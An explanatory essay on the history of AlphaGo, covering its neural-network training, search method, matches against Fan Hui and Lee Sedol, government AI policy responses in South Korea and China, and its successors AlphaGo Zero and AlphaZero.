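Researchers had known for two decades that a neural network could learn a board game by playing itself. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program with one hidden layer, reached a superhuman level in the 1990s. Attempts to repeat this in chess, checkers and Go were less successful, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Plaat writes that researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, and that many students had confirmed this in their master's theses.

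DeepMind changed that view with a program that learned to play Atari video games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a convolutional network the last four screen images and trained it to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. Correct estimates must agree with each other from one moment to the next. The value of an action should equal the reward r that follows it plus the value of the best action in the next situation, s′. The loss measures the disagreement:

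L = (r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

The factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The target is computed from the network's own earlier estimates, so training can oscillate or fail. Successive screens are also nearly identical, so training could adjust the network too strongly to its current behavior. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by storing the last million frames and training on random samples from them.

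The same network design and settings beat earlier learning methods on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes a later version that beat earlier methods on 43 of 49 games. It scored above 75% of a professional games tester's level on more than half of the 49.

The Atari work mattered for AlphaGo mainly because it showed that a deep convolutional network could learn from rewards without its training breaking down. AlphaGo used a different learning rule and, unlike the Atari player, looked ahead. David Silver, Koray Kavukcuoglu and others worked on both programs.

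### Networks that predicted expert moves

The other forerunner, much closer to AlphaGo, was a small convolutional network that Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained in 2008 to predict experts' moves. A Go position is a grid, like a small picture, and the expert's next move is one of 361 points, so predicting it resembles choosing one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories for a picture. The network chose the expert's move 34.6% of the time, about as often as Crazy Stone's fitted patterns, but was too weak to play a reasonable game.

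After working on AlexNet, Sutskever joined DeepMind researchers in 2014 to try Go again with a deeper network. Maddison, Sutskever and their colleagues trained a 12-layer network on 27 million positions, and it predicted the expert's move 55% of the time. Aja Huang, a member of the team and a 6-dan amateur, scored about 52% on a sample of the same positions. The expert's move was among the network's ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time. Searching four moves deep with only ten moves per position would mean considering 10,000 lines, compared with about 4 billion if all 250 possible moves were included.

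Depth and size improved play even more than they improved prediction. The smallest network, with three layers, predicted 37.5% of moves and won 3% of its games against GnuGo, an older program that did not use Monte Carlo search. The 12-layer network won 97%. Both networks played the move to which they assigned the highest probability, without looking ahead.

Many of the games in the training data came from fairly weak players, so the researchers added each player's rank to the input and set it to the highest rank during play. Against a fixed opponent, the network won 68% of games when imitating a 9-dan player and 49% when imitating a 1-dan player.

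In the same month, Clark and Storkey, working independently in Edinburgh, published a smaller, eight-layer network that they had trained for four days on a single graphics card. It predicted 44% of moves in KGS games, beat the same older program in about 86% of games and won 12% of its games against Fuego. Two groups published similar results at the same time, which suggests that the idea was not hard to find once convolutional networks had succeeded with photographs.

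Without search, Maddison and colleagues' network won only 11% of games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 rollouts per move. Clark and Storkey wrote that the most obvious next step was to use a network to suggest moves to a tree search. Maddison and colleagues had already tried this, and the combination beat their network alone in 87% of games. Both groups had networks that could choose promising moves, but neither had one that could estimate which player was winning.

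### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks

DeepMind trained AlphaGo in stages. The first stage repeated the move-prediction work with a 13-layer policy network, which gives each possible move a probability. Write p_σ(a|s) for the probability of move a in position s, where σ stands for the network's weights. If a is the move that the human player chose, each training step changes the weights by

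Δσ ∝ ∂ log p_σ(a|s) / ∂σ

The right-hand side is the slope of the logarithm of that probability, so each step makes the human's move slightly more likely. This supervised learning used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on KGS, and took about three weeks on 50 graphics cards. Its layer sizes give the network a total of about 3.9 million weights, a fifteenth as many as AlexNet had.

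The designers gave the network 48 numbers for each point on the board. Besides the positions of the stones, these included how many liberties a group had, how recently someone had played there and how many stones a move would capture. Two of the numbers covered a common capturing sequence called a ladder. Most of this information follows directly from the rules. The best prediction accuracy was 57.0% with the full input and 55.7% with only the board and the move history.

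Predicting human moves is not quite the same as winning. In the second stage, DeepMind copied the network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning, in games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Changing opponents kept it from learning tricks that worked only against its current self. If ρ stands for the copy's weights and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the update for each move is

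Δρ ∝ (∂ log p_ρ(a|s) / ∂ρ) · z

Training makes every move the network played in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. Because one result is weak evidence about any single move, the method needs many games. DeepMind used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, which took one day. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of games against Pachi, which the earlier imitation network had beaten 11% of the time.

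The third stage produced the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. It supplied what Go programs had lacked for decades, a good score for an unfinished game. Its target is the average result when the second-stage network plays both sides from position s:

v(s) = E[z | s, both sides play p_ρ]

With θ for the value network's weights, the training step is

Δθ ∝ (∂v_θ(s) / ∂θ) · (z − v_θ(s))

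Each step of gradient descent on the squared error raises the estimate if it was too low and lowers it if it was too high.

DeepMind first tried this on the human games, but the network overfitted. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network could memorise how each game ended. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. To fix this, DeepMind generated more than 30 million new games and took a single position from each. In each game, the imitation network played up to a randomly chosen move number, the program made one completely random legal move, and the stronger network then played both sides to the end. The training set paired the position after the random move with the game's final result. With this data, the error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

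A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging rollouts played by the stronger policy network, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

### How the search used the networks

AlphaGo's search follows the same four steps as other Monte Carlo tree searches, but the networks guide them. On the way down the tree, it chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√(ΣN) / (1 + N)

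Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for certain loss to +1 for certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and ΣN is the total for all moves in the position. DeepMind set the constant c to 5.

Suppose a position has three legal moves and 100 simulations have passed through it. The square root is then 10, and the second term is 50P/(1 + N).

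| Move | Average result Q | Probability P | Tries N | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.60 | 70 | 30/71 = 0.42 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.36 | 24 | 18/25 = 0.72 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.04 | 6 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 0.49 |

The search tries B next, even though A has the best average so far, because B has had fewer tries than its probability warrants. Move C has had fewer still and has a better average than B, but the policy network gives it a low probability. If all three moves had the same probability, C's second term would be about 2.4 and the search would choose it. The policy network's probabilities save effort because, in a real position with 250 moves, most moves get hardly any tries.

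At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo judges the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a rollout gives a result z of +1 or −1. AlphaGo combines them with a weight λ, which DeepMind set to one half:

V = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z

If the path through B leads to a position with v = −0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, then V = 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.6. B's average over 25 tries falls to (24 × 0.15 − 0.6)/25 = 0.12. Its sum drops to 0.82 while A's stays at 0.84, so the next simulation goes through A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. This is safer than choosing the move with the highest average, which may rest on a few lucky results.

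The rollouts, which played games through to the end, needed a much faster way to choose moves than the policy network. A simple formula that weighted patterns of stones chose a move in 2 millionths of a second, while the policy network took 3 thousandths. The formula matched the expert's move only 24% of the time. Ordinary processors ran the search and the rollouts while graphics cards evaluated the networks in parallel.

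To choose which moves to consider, AlphaGo used the probabilities P from the network that imitated humans, although the self-trained network was the stronger player. DeepMind found that the whole program played better this way. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because human players consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Self-play therefore affected AlphaGo's moves only through the value network.

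### How much of the strength came from the networks

DeepMind measured the contribution of each part by making versions of AlphaGo without it and playing them against each other and against older programs. It reported their strength as Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins. If the difference is d, the stronger side's chance of winning is

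1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the Elo scale, a 230-point lead gives a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.575)) = 0.79, or 79%, as Silver and colleagues state. The paper prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would give only 64%. A 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

All the AlphaGo versions in the table ran on one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics cards, and had five seconds per move. Versions without the policy network took their move probabilities from a simple pattern formula.

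| Program | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, complete | yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| Without the value network | yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| Without rollouts | yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| Value network and search only | no | yes | no | 1655 |
| Policy network without search | yes | no | no | 1517 |
| Search without either network | no | no | yes | 1457 |
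| Crazy Stone | no | no | yes | 1929 |

AlphaGo needs both its neural networks and search to reach its rating of 2890. With search and rollouts but neither network, it rates 1457. The policy network alone, without search or position evaluation, rates 1517. Both of these reduced versions are more than 400 points weaker than Crazy Stone.

The comparison with search alone also slightly overstates the networks' contribution. AlphaGo's rollouts used less hand-written Go knowledge than those of the best older programs, which is one reason AlphaGo without networks was so much weaker than Crazy Stone. The complete program's lead over Crazy Stone is a fairer measure of the advance. That lead was 961 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of more than 99%.

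The version of AlphaGo without rollouts gives the clearest evidence for deep learning. It used only networks to judge moves and positions, yet it rated about 250 points above Crazy Stone and won 74% of their games. The value network could thus replace the random playouts that every strong program had depended on since 2006, although the complete program did best with both. The two methods seem to make different errors. The value network estimates the result if strong players finished the game, while a rollout plays one continuation to an exact score, but with weaker moves.

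The four-digit ratings are more reliable for ranking the versions than for measuring the exact gaps between them. Under the rating formula, the version with rollouts but no value network should have won 80% of its games against the version with the value network but no rollouts. Silver and colleagues report that it won 61%.

A more accurate network did not always make a better program. The 57.0% accuracy came from a larger network that processed every position in all eight rotations and reflections and averaged the results. Without search, this network won 69% of games against the one AlphaGo used, which was 55.4% accurate. Inside AlphaGo it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5 and the search could use it far less often in the time available. A larger network without the averaging took only about 2 milliseconds longer per evaluation and was a slight improvement,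 winning 55% of games.

More computing power also made AlphaGo stronger, but the gains shrank quickly. In tests at two seconds per move, it was rated 2181 with one graphics card, 2738 with two and 2890 with eight. DeepMind also built a distributed version that ran on many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics cards. This version was rated 3140 and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. Increasing the number of graphics cards to 280 added only 28 points. Even with one card, AlphaGo was rated above Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 processors and no graphics cards, so its lead over earlier programs did not depend on a large computer.

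### The results against other programs and Fan Hui

The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When DeepMind gave the opponents four extra stones at the start to make the games closer, AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. The distributed version won all its games against other programs.

From 5 to 9 October 2015, the distributed version of AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the last three European championships, at DeepMind's offices in London. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. It won the first game by only 2.5 points, and Fan Hui resigned the other four. DeepMind kept the match secret until the Nature paper appeared in January 2016.

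The two sides also played five informal games, which AlphaGo won 3–2. In the formal games each player had an hour, followed by three periods of 30 seconds, while the informal games had only the 30-second periods. Fan Hui had chosen the conditions, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. The informal games are still evidence of playing strength, and AlphaGo's total of eight wins in ten is less one-sided than its 5–0 formal result.

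DeepMind placed all its programs on the human rating scale using only those ten games against one player, Fan Hui, at two different speeds. It set his rating at 2908, which put the distributed AlphaGo 232 points higher and the single-machine version at about his level.

During the match, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because its networks selected which positions to examine and evaluated them more accurately. Silver and colleagues concluded that the program played at the level of the strongest human players. The games against Fan Hui could not show this, because many professionals were far stronger than Fan, a 2-dan European champion. DeepMind tested the claim in March 2016 in a match against Lee Sedol in Seoul.

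## The Seoul match, 2016: who learned about deep learning from AlphaGo

Lee Sedol held the highest professional rank, 9 dan, and had won 18 international titles when he faced AlphaGo in a Seoul hotel in March 2016. He had predicted that he would win in a landslide. The match lasted five games whatever the score, and the winner would receive $1 million. Each player had two hours per game, twice as long as in the formal games against Fan Hui, plus three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won 4–1, and every game ended by resignation.

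| Game | Date | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | White | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | Black | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | White | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | Black | Lee Sedol | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | White | AlphaGo | 280 |

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said during the match that AlphaGo was using about as much computing power as it had against Fan Hui, because adding machines to the search made it only slightly stronger. Most of its improvement since October therefore had to come from something else, presumably further training.

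### Moves 37 and 78

The best-known move of the match was move 37 of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Human players seldom do this so far from the edge, because it lets the opponent secure the territory along the edge. Commentators at first thought it was a mistake, and Lee took unusually long to answer. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The professional player An Younggil also admired the move, but thought Lee answered it superbly and the lead changed several times before the endgame.

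Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This number comes from the policy network, which imitated human players, so it measures how unusual the move was for a human, not how good it was.

The search could still choose move 37. Under the rule that DeepMind published for the 2015 version, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × √n after n simulations. After 50,000 simulations the bonus is about 0.11, enough for a first try if the best alternative has an average result of about 0.1. The bonus shrinks with every further try, so AlphaGo must have played move 37 because simulations of it kept leading to good positions.

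In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 wedged a white stone between two black ones near the centre of the board. Google DeepMind gives this move the same probability, 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly but still estimated its chance of winning at 70% on move 79. The estimate collapsed around move 87, and AlphaGo then played a run of plainly bad moves. It resigned when the estimate fell below 20%. David Ormerod, who analysed the game for the website Go Game Guru, suspected a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends little time on moves that look unlikely and so can miss one that decides the game. The low probability fits that explanation, although Ormerod wrote before DeepMind had published an analysis.

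In May 2017 DeepMind took a stronger version of AlphaGo to Wuzhen in eastern China to play Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Ke Jie lost all three games, the last on 27 May. After that, nobody could reasonably doubt that the program was stronger than any human player.

### The public

Hassabis and DeepMind's AlphaGo page both put the audience of the Seoul match at over 200 million people, without giving a source. About 60 million people watched Chinese-language coverage of the first game, while the English-language online commentary averaged 80,000 viewers and peaked at about 100,000. A total of 200 million is plausible for five games followed across East Asia, but only a tiny part of the live audience seems to have watched in English. Many English speakers probably learned the details later, from a 2017 documentary that DeepMind put online for free in 2020.

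Accounts conflict on how many people watched Ke Jie's match. Newsweek (2019) describes most of China watching him lose, in a passage that draws on Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor whose book *AI Superpowers* presents the match as a national turning point. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017), published only two months after the match, reported that Beijing had blocked live coverage of it. The news certainly reached people in China, but it is doubtful that a huge audience watched live.

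The reaction was strongest in South Korea. South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* cites a Korean headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a newspaper's Go correspondent who said that many people drank that night. Sung and Hwang (2017) wrote in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies* that terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "fourth industrial revolution" had become widely known among ordinary Koreans since the match. This was the two policy researchers' judgment rather than a survey finding, and neither term refers to neural networks.

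Some Koreans did hear about deep learning. In a *Korea Report* programme broadcast that June (SBS Biz, 2016), Kim Young-kyo told viewers that the newest AI differs from older computing because it keeps learning by itself, through machine learning and deep learning. AlphaGo prompted the programme, which also discussed IBM's Watson, best known for winning a television quiz.

In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI policy at Oxford, says that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's leading search engine, jumped after the Seoul match. They jumped similarly late in 2016, after the Obama administration published three reports on AI policy. These searches show interest in AI in general, but not whether people had heard of neural networks, let alone reinforcement learning.

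### South Korea's trillion won

On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won on AI over five years. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* describes the centrepiece as a research institute near Seoul, which private companies would set up and the government would support with project money.

Evidence beyond the timing suggests that AlphaGo caused this announcement. According to Gizmodo, President Park Geun-hye said that "thanks to the 'AlphaGo shock,' we have learned the importance of AI". Politicians have reason to tie a new programme to the biggest story of the week, but government analysts gave the same explanation. One was Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates science budgets, in a 2016 study of spending priorities, *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*.

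By Lee Dong-wook's figures, the government would have spent 744 billion won on AI by 2020 if existing programmes had continued on their 2016 course, so the announcement added only about 260 billion won (roughly $220 million). In August the government named AI one of five national growth engines and planned a 768-billion-won project. Ministries and companies competed for the money, and Lee Dong-wook reports that some relabelled existing projects as AI.

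Little of the money in the 2016 budget was for the methods behind AlphaGo:

| Area of the 2016 AI budget | Billion won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brain science and engineering | 47.6 | 35% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 23.8 | 18% |
| Computer vision | 10.8 | 8% |
| Machine learning | 2.9 | 2% |
| All areas | 135.2 | 100% |

Some projects under computer vision may have used neural networks too, so 2% probably understates their share. Even so, the government was spending eight times as much on knowledge and reasoning as on machine learning. The experts in Lee Dong-wook's survey ranked machine learning as the most important core AI technology, and the study recommended it as one of the main uses for the extra money that the match had brought in for AI as a whole.

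South Korea was also interested in AI before the match. In 2013 the science ministry announced that a computer would be the country's quiz champion in 2017. *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, 2016), which proposed a national AI policy, was submitted on 15 February, three weeks before the first game. According to Gizmodo, the new research institute was reportedly already being prepared. AlphaGo seems to have made an existing policy larger and more urgent, and very probably determined the date of the announcement.

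### China's 2017 plan

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many writers trace the plan to AlphaGo's defeat of a Go champion, though they disagree about which one. They call the defeat a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 frightened the United States into spending heavily on space and technology. Kai-Fu Lee chooses Ke Jie's defeat and notes that the plan followed less than two months later. A Star Tribune review of Lee's book dates the moment to 27 May 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations names the match against Lee Sedol a year earlier.

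The order of events makes Ke Jie's match an unlikely cause. Most of the policy dates below come from Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). The dates of the final plan come from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | "Internet Plus" plan includes support for AI services and leading AI companies |
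| March 2016 | Lee Sedol loses to AlphaGo |
| April 2016 | Five-year plan for the robotics industry |
| May 2016 | Three-year plan for "Internet Plus" and AI |
| October–December 2016 | Obama administration publishes three AI reports |
| February 2017 | "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" becomes a national megaproject |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie loses to AlphaGo |
| 8 July 2017 | State Council completes its AI plan |
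| 20 July 2017 | State Council publishes the plan |

The completed plan came only six weeks after Ke Jie's last game, and it sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 and assigns work across research, industry, education and defence. The government had already made AI a megaproject, with substantial funding, three months before the match. The argument that Ke Jie's defeat caused the plan relies almost entirely on timing, and the earlier dates weaken it.

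The case for the Seoul match is better. Ding reports that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory a Sputnik moment that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. Fortune (2016) reported that by the end of March 2016, Chinese specialists had held a forum on the "AlphaGo War between Man and Machine" and a Chinese team was planning to challenge the program. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology whom Boston Global Forum also interviewed, says another reason for official interest was that Go is similar enough to warfare for success in the game to suggest that AI might help with military decisions.

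Yet Ding calls it a common myth that the 2017 plan began China's AI planning. Local governments and companies were making their own plans, and important parts of the national plan came from older science programmes. New America's essay describes the government as taking advantage of private development that was well under way, since Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had invested in AI long before the plan.

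*Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), published between the two matches, gives the most direct view of Chinese planners' thinking. Pan Yunhe was a senior member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which had proposed the "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" programme, and he later headed the plan's advisory committee. Pan writes that AlphaGo shocked the media and attracted worldwide attention, and uses it as the first example of how AI can turn large amounts of data into knowledge. But the article begins with investment by American technology companies, and it calls deep learning the hottest technology in industry when discussing Google's 2013 purchase of Hinton's company. Pan thinks social demand and the spread of data, sensors and the internet drive AI more strongly than research does.

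The State Council's explanation is closer to Pan's than to Kai-Fu Lee's. In describing the strategic situation, the Council lists deep learning among several new features of AI and warns that the major developed countries are making AI a national strategy, but it does not mention AlphaGo. The omission is weak evidence, because a government would be unlikely to justify a national plan by citing a defeat at a board game. The concern about foreign governments, however, fits what Ding and Kania say about the American reports. Some Chinese officials took the reports to mean that the United States was far ahead in AI planning, and according to Kania the reports received more attention in China than in the United States.

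Other governments also acted on AI in 2016. SPRI, a South Korean software policy institute, lists AI strategies or new AI bodies from the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, all dated between April and December. AlphaGo may have alarmed all four governments, or they may have been responding to the same commercial boom and to each other. The dates alone don't show which. Based on the advisers' testimony, the Seoul match probably added urgency in China, but there is no good reason to think that without it China would have had no national AI plan.

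Investment in Chinese AI companies had also begun to grow earlier. Ding cites a count in which more Chinese AI companies were founded, and more money was invested in them, from 2014 to 2016 than in all the years before. Kai-Fu Lee presents China's 48% share of the world's AI venture funding in 2017 as a response to the government's plan, but the plan appeared only in the second half of that year. According to the market-research firm ABI Research, as cited by Boston Global Forum, the Chinese total of nearly $5 billion came from 19 investments, compared with 155 in the United States. A few large deals could therefore have produced most of the change.

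### Researchers and students

Machine-learning researchers had discovered neural networks before the Seoul match, as the ImageNet contest had already shown. Broader evidence comes from *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, in MIT Technology Review, for which Karen Hao (2019) tracked how often particular words appeared in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of a large open archive from 1993 to November 2018. The share of papers that mentioned neural networks rose sharply after AlexNet's win in 2012, more than three years before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

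Reinforcement learning became popular later. Hao finds that its share of machine-learning papers rose rapidly only in the last few years of the data, and credits AlphaGo with an immediate effect on researchers. Hao dates the decisive match to October 2015 and calls AlphaGo's opponent the world champion. But the October match was against Fan Hui and was still secret at the end of 2015, so researchers in general can't have reacted to it that year.

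With the date corrected, AlphaGo is still a reasonable explanation for part of the rise, but the evidence is again timing. *Nature* published the improved version of DeepMind's Atari player in February 2015, only eleven months before the AlphaGo paper. Yearly counts can hardly separate the effects of two celebrated DeepMind results published so close together. AlphaGo also made only a partial case for reinforcement learning, since the network that suggested its moves had learned by imitating people. As Hao notes, the archive contains only a fraction of each year's research, and a paper can mention a method in its abstract without using it.

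The wider AI field recognized AlphaGo partly for its combination of methods. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's oldest conferences, gave the AlphaGo team its first Marvin Minsky Medal. Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the awards committee, praised the program for combining classic AI techniques with modern machine learning. Researchers who had spent their careers on search could see AlphaGo as a success for their own tradition as much as for neural networks.

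The clearest link between AlphaGo and students is government policy. China's 2017 plan provided for AI to become a separate academic discipline, with pilot AI institutes to train people. In South Korea, the experts Lee Dong-wook consulted wanted more support for doctoral training and warned against crash courses and new certificates. A rise in university enrolments after 2016 would be hard to attribute to AlphaGo, because companies had been hiring deep-learning specialists away from universities for several years, which already gave students a strong reason to enter the field.

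### The tenth anniversary

Hassabis published *From games to biology and beyond* on 10 March 2026, ten years to the day after move 37. He writes that AlphaGo's victory "heralded the beginning" of the modern era in AI, and DeepMind describes the match on its page as the one that "sparked the modern AI revolution". In a statement on the same page, Lee Sedol, now an adjunct professor at UNIST, a South Korean university, calls AlphaGo "a definitive preview of the AI era" and compares it to a road map from the future.

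Hassabis claims that the match helped cause what came later, while Lee claims that it let people see what was coming. Lee's claim is easier to defend. During the match he insisted that the defeat was his own and not mankind's, but when he retired in 2019, he said that AI was an opponent nobody could defeat.

DeepMind has an interest in both statements. Hassabis is its chief executive, the article promotes its current Gemini models, and Lee's words appear on its website. The statements could still be true, but this interest is a reason to compare AlphaGo with other possible turning points.

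AlexNet has a much stronger claim than AlphaGo to have made neural networks popular among researchers. It came first, and the changes in the image contest and in the paper counts followed it closely. Among the general public outside East Asia, ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, has a stronger claim than AlphaGo. Anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT and form an opinion, whereas most people could not tell whether move 37 was brilliant or a blunder until a professional explained it. OpenAI did not owe its existence to AlphaGo's fame either, since Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on both AlexNet and AlphaGo, helped found the company in December 2015, a month before DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

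AlphaGo most clearly influenced the South Korean public and government, which it reached more than six years before ChatGPT was released. It probably also influenced Chinese officials, though that effect is easy to exaggerate, and it plausibly influenced reinforcement-learning researchers. Most of these people learned from the match that AI had become powerful, but relatively few learned that neural networks were the reason.

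Hassabis also argues that AlphaGo's mixture of neural networks, search and reinforcement learning led to later systems in mathematics and science. This technical claim does not depend on how many people watched the match. Testing it requires looking at how well the method worked without human games to learn from, and on problems other than Go.

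## AlphaGo Zero and later systems: how far the method carried beyond Go

The program that beat Lee Sedol had learned from human games, and its designers had given it Go knowledge of their own. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe four changes:

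- AlphaGo Zero learned from no human games.
- Its network saw no hand-made features such as liberties or ladders. For each point on the board it received 17 numbers instead of 48, which record both sides' stones over the last eight positions and which colour is to move.
- One network did the work of two, giving both the move probabilities and an estimate of the winner.
- The search no longer used rollouts, so the network alone judged unfinished positions.

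The program still had the rules, which determine the legal moves and the winner. It also used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections.

### How search and network improve each other

The network, with weights θ, turns a position s into a list of move probabilities p and a value v between −1 and +1:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

A Monte Carlo tree search, much like AlphaGo's, uses these numbers to run 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. It then turns the number of times N it has tried each move a into a new set of probabilities:

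π_a ∝ N(s, a)^(1/τ)

When the setting τ is 1, a move's probability is its share of the tries. A lower τ gives the most-tried move a larger share of the probability. The new probabilities usually favour much better moves than p does, because the search has explored what could follow each move.

The program plays both sides of a game with moves drawn from π and scores the final position by the rules. For every position in the game it stores π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network to minimise

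l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term pushes the value towards the actual result, and the second pushes the network's probabilities towards those of the search. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, penalises large weights to limit overfitting. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better games to learn from.

In the earlier example of AlphaGo's search, three moves had probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04 and received 70, 24 and 6 tries. With τ = 1, the targets π are 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06. The second term of the loss is 0.796, and its minimum is 0.761, when p equals π. Training therefore makes the first and third moves more likely and the second less likely. If the network's value was 0.3 and the player to move lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.3)² = 1.69, and training lowers the network's value for that position.

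In AlphaGo Zero, the search supplies a separate training target for every position, even in lost games. This gives the network more to learn from than AlphaGo's self-play stage, which made every move of a won game more likely, including the mistakes.

At first the network's judgments were worthless, so the only reliable information came from the scores of finished games. After three hours the program played greedily to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of which groups can survive. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred new variations. It learned ladders surprisingly late, though they are one of the first things people learn.

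### What AlphaGo Zero gained by dropping human games

AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and covered 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, its rating passed that of the AlphaGo version that had played Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100–0, using four of Google's TPU chips while the older version used 48.

DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games and compared it with earlier versions, allowing five seconds per move. The ratings use the same Elo scale as before.

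| Program | Human games | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network without search | no | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as the complete program that beat Fan Hui. In 2015, the policy network alone had an Elo rating of only 1,517. Much of the strength that had once required search was now in the network's weights, but search still added 2,130 points and was far from unnecessary.

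AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but kept human games and hand-made features. In January 2017 it won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. It was rated 1,119 Elo points above the version that played Lee Sedol, more than three quarters of AlphaGo Zero's 1,446-point lead over that version. This suggests that human knowledge had not been the main thing holding the program back.

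Part of the improvement seems to have come from the network design. The new network used residual blocks, which add their input to their output so that the training signal can pass through many layers without fading. The idea came from ResNet, the 2015 ImageNet winner. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games and found that residual blocks added over 600 Elo points and merging the two networks added about 600 more.

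Learning from human games did seem to limit how well a program could play, at least somewhat, since AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Human examples were therefore unnecessary for Go and probably a slight handicap, and most of the improvement came from better networks.

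### AlphaZero: chess and shogi

Go suits convolutional networks unusually well because a pattern of stones mostly means the same thing anywhere on the board. Chess suits them less well because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in one move. Shogi, or Japanese chess, also lets players put captured pieces back on the board.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi as well as Go, and called the result AlphaZero. They dropped AlphaGo Zero's use of board rotations and reflections, allowed for draws, and used nearly the same settings for all three games. They still had to train a separate network from scratch for each game.

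| Opponent | AlphaZero wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days (Go) | 60 | – | 40 |

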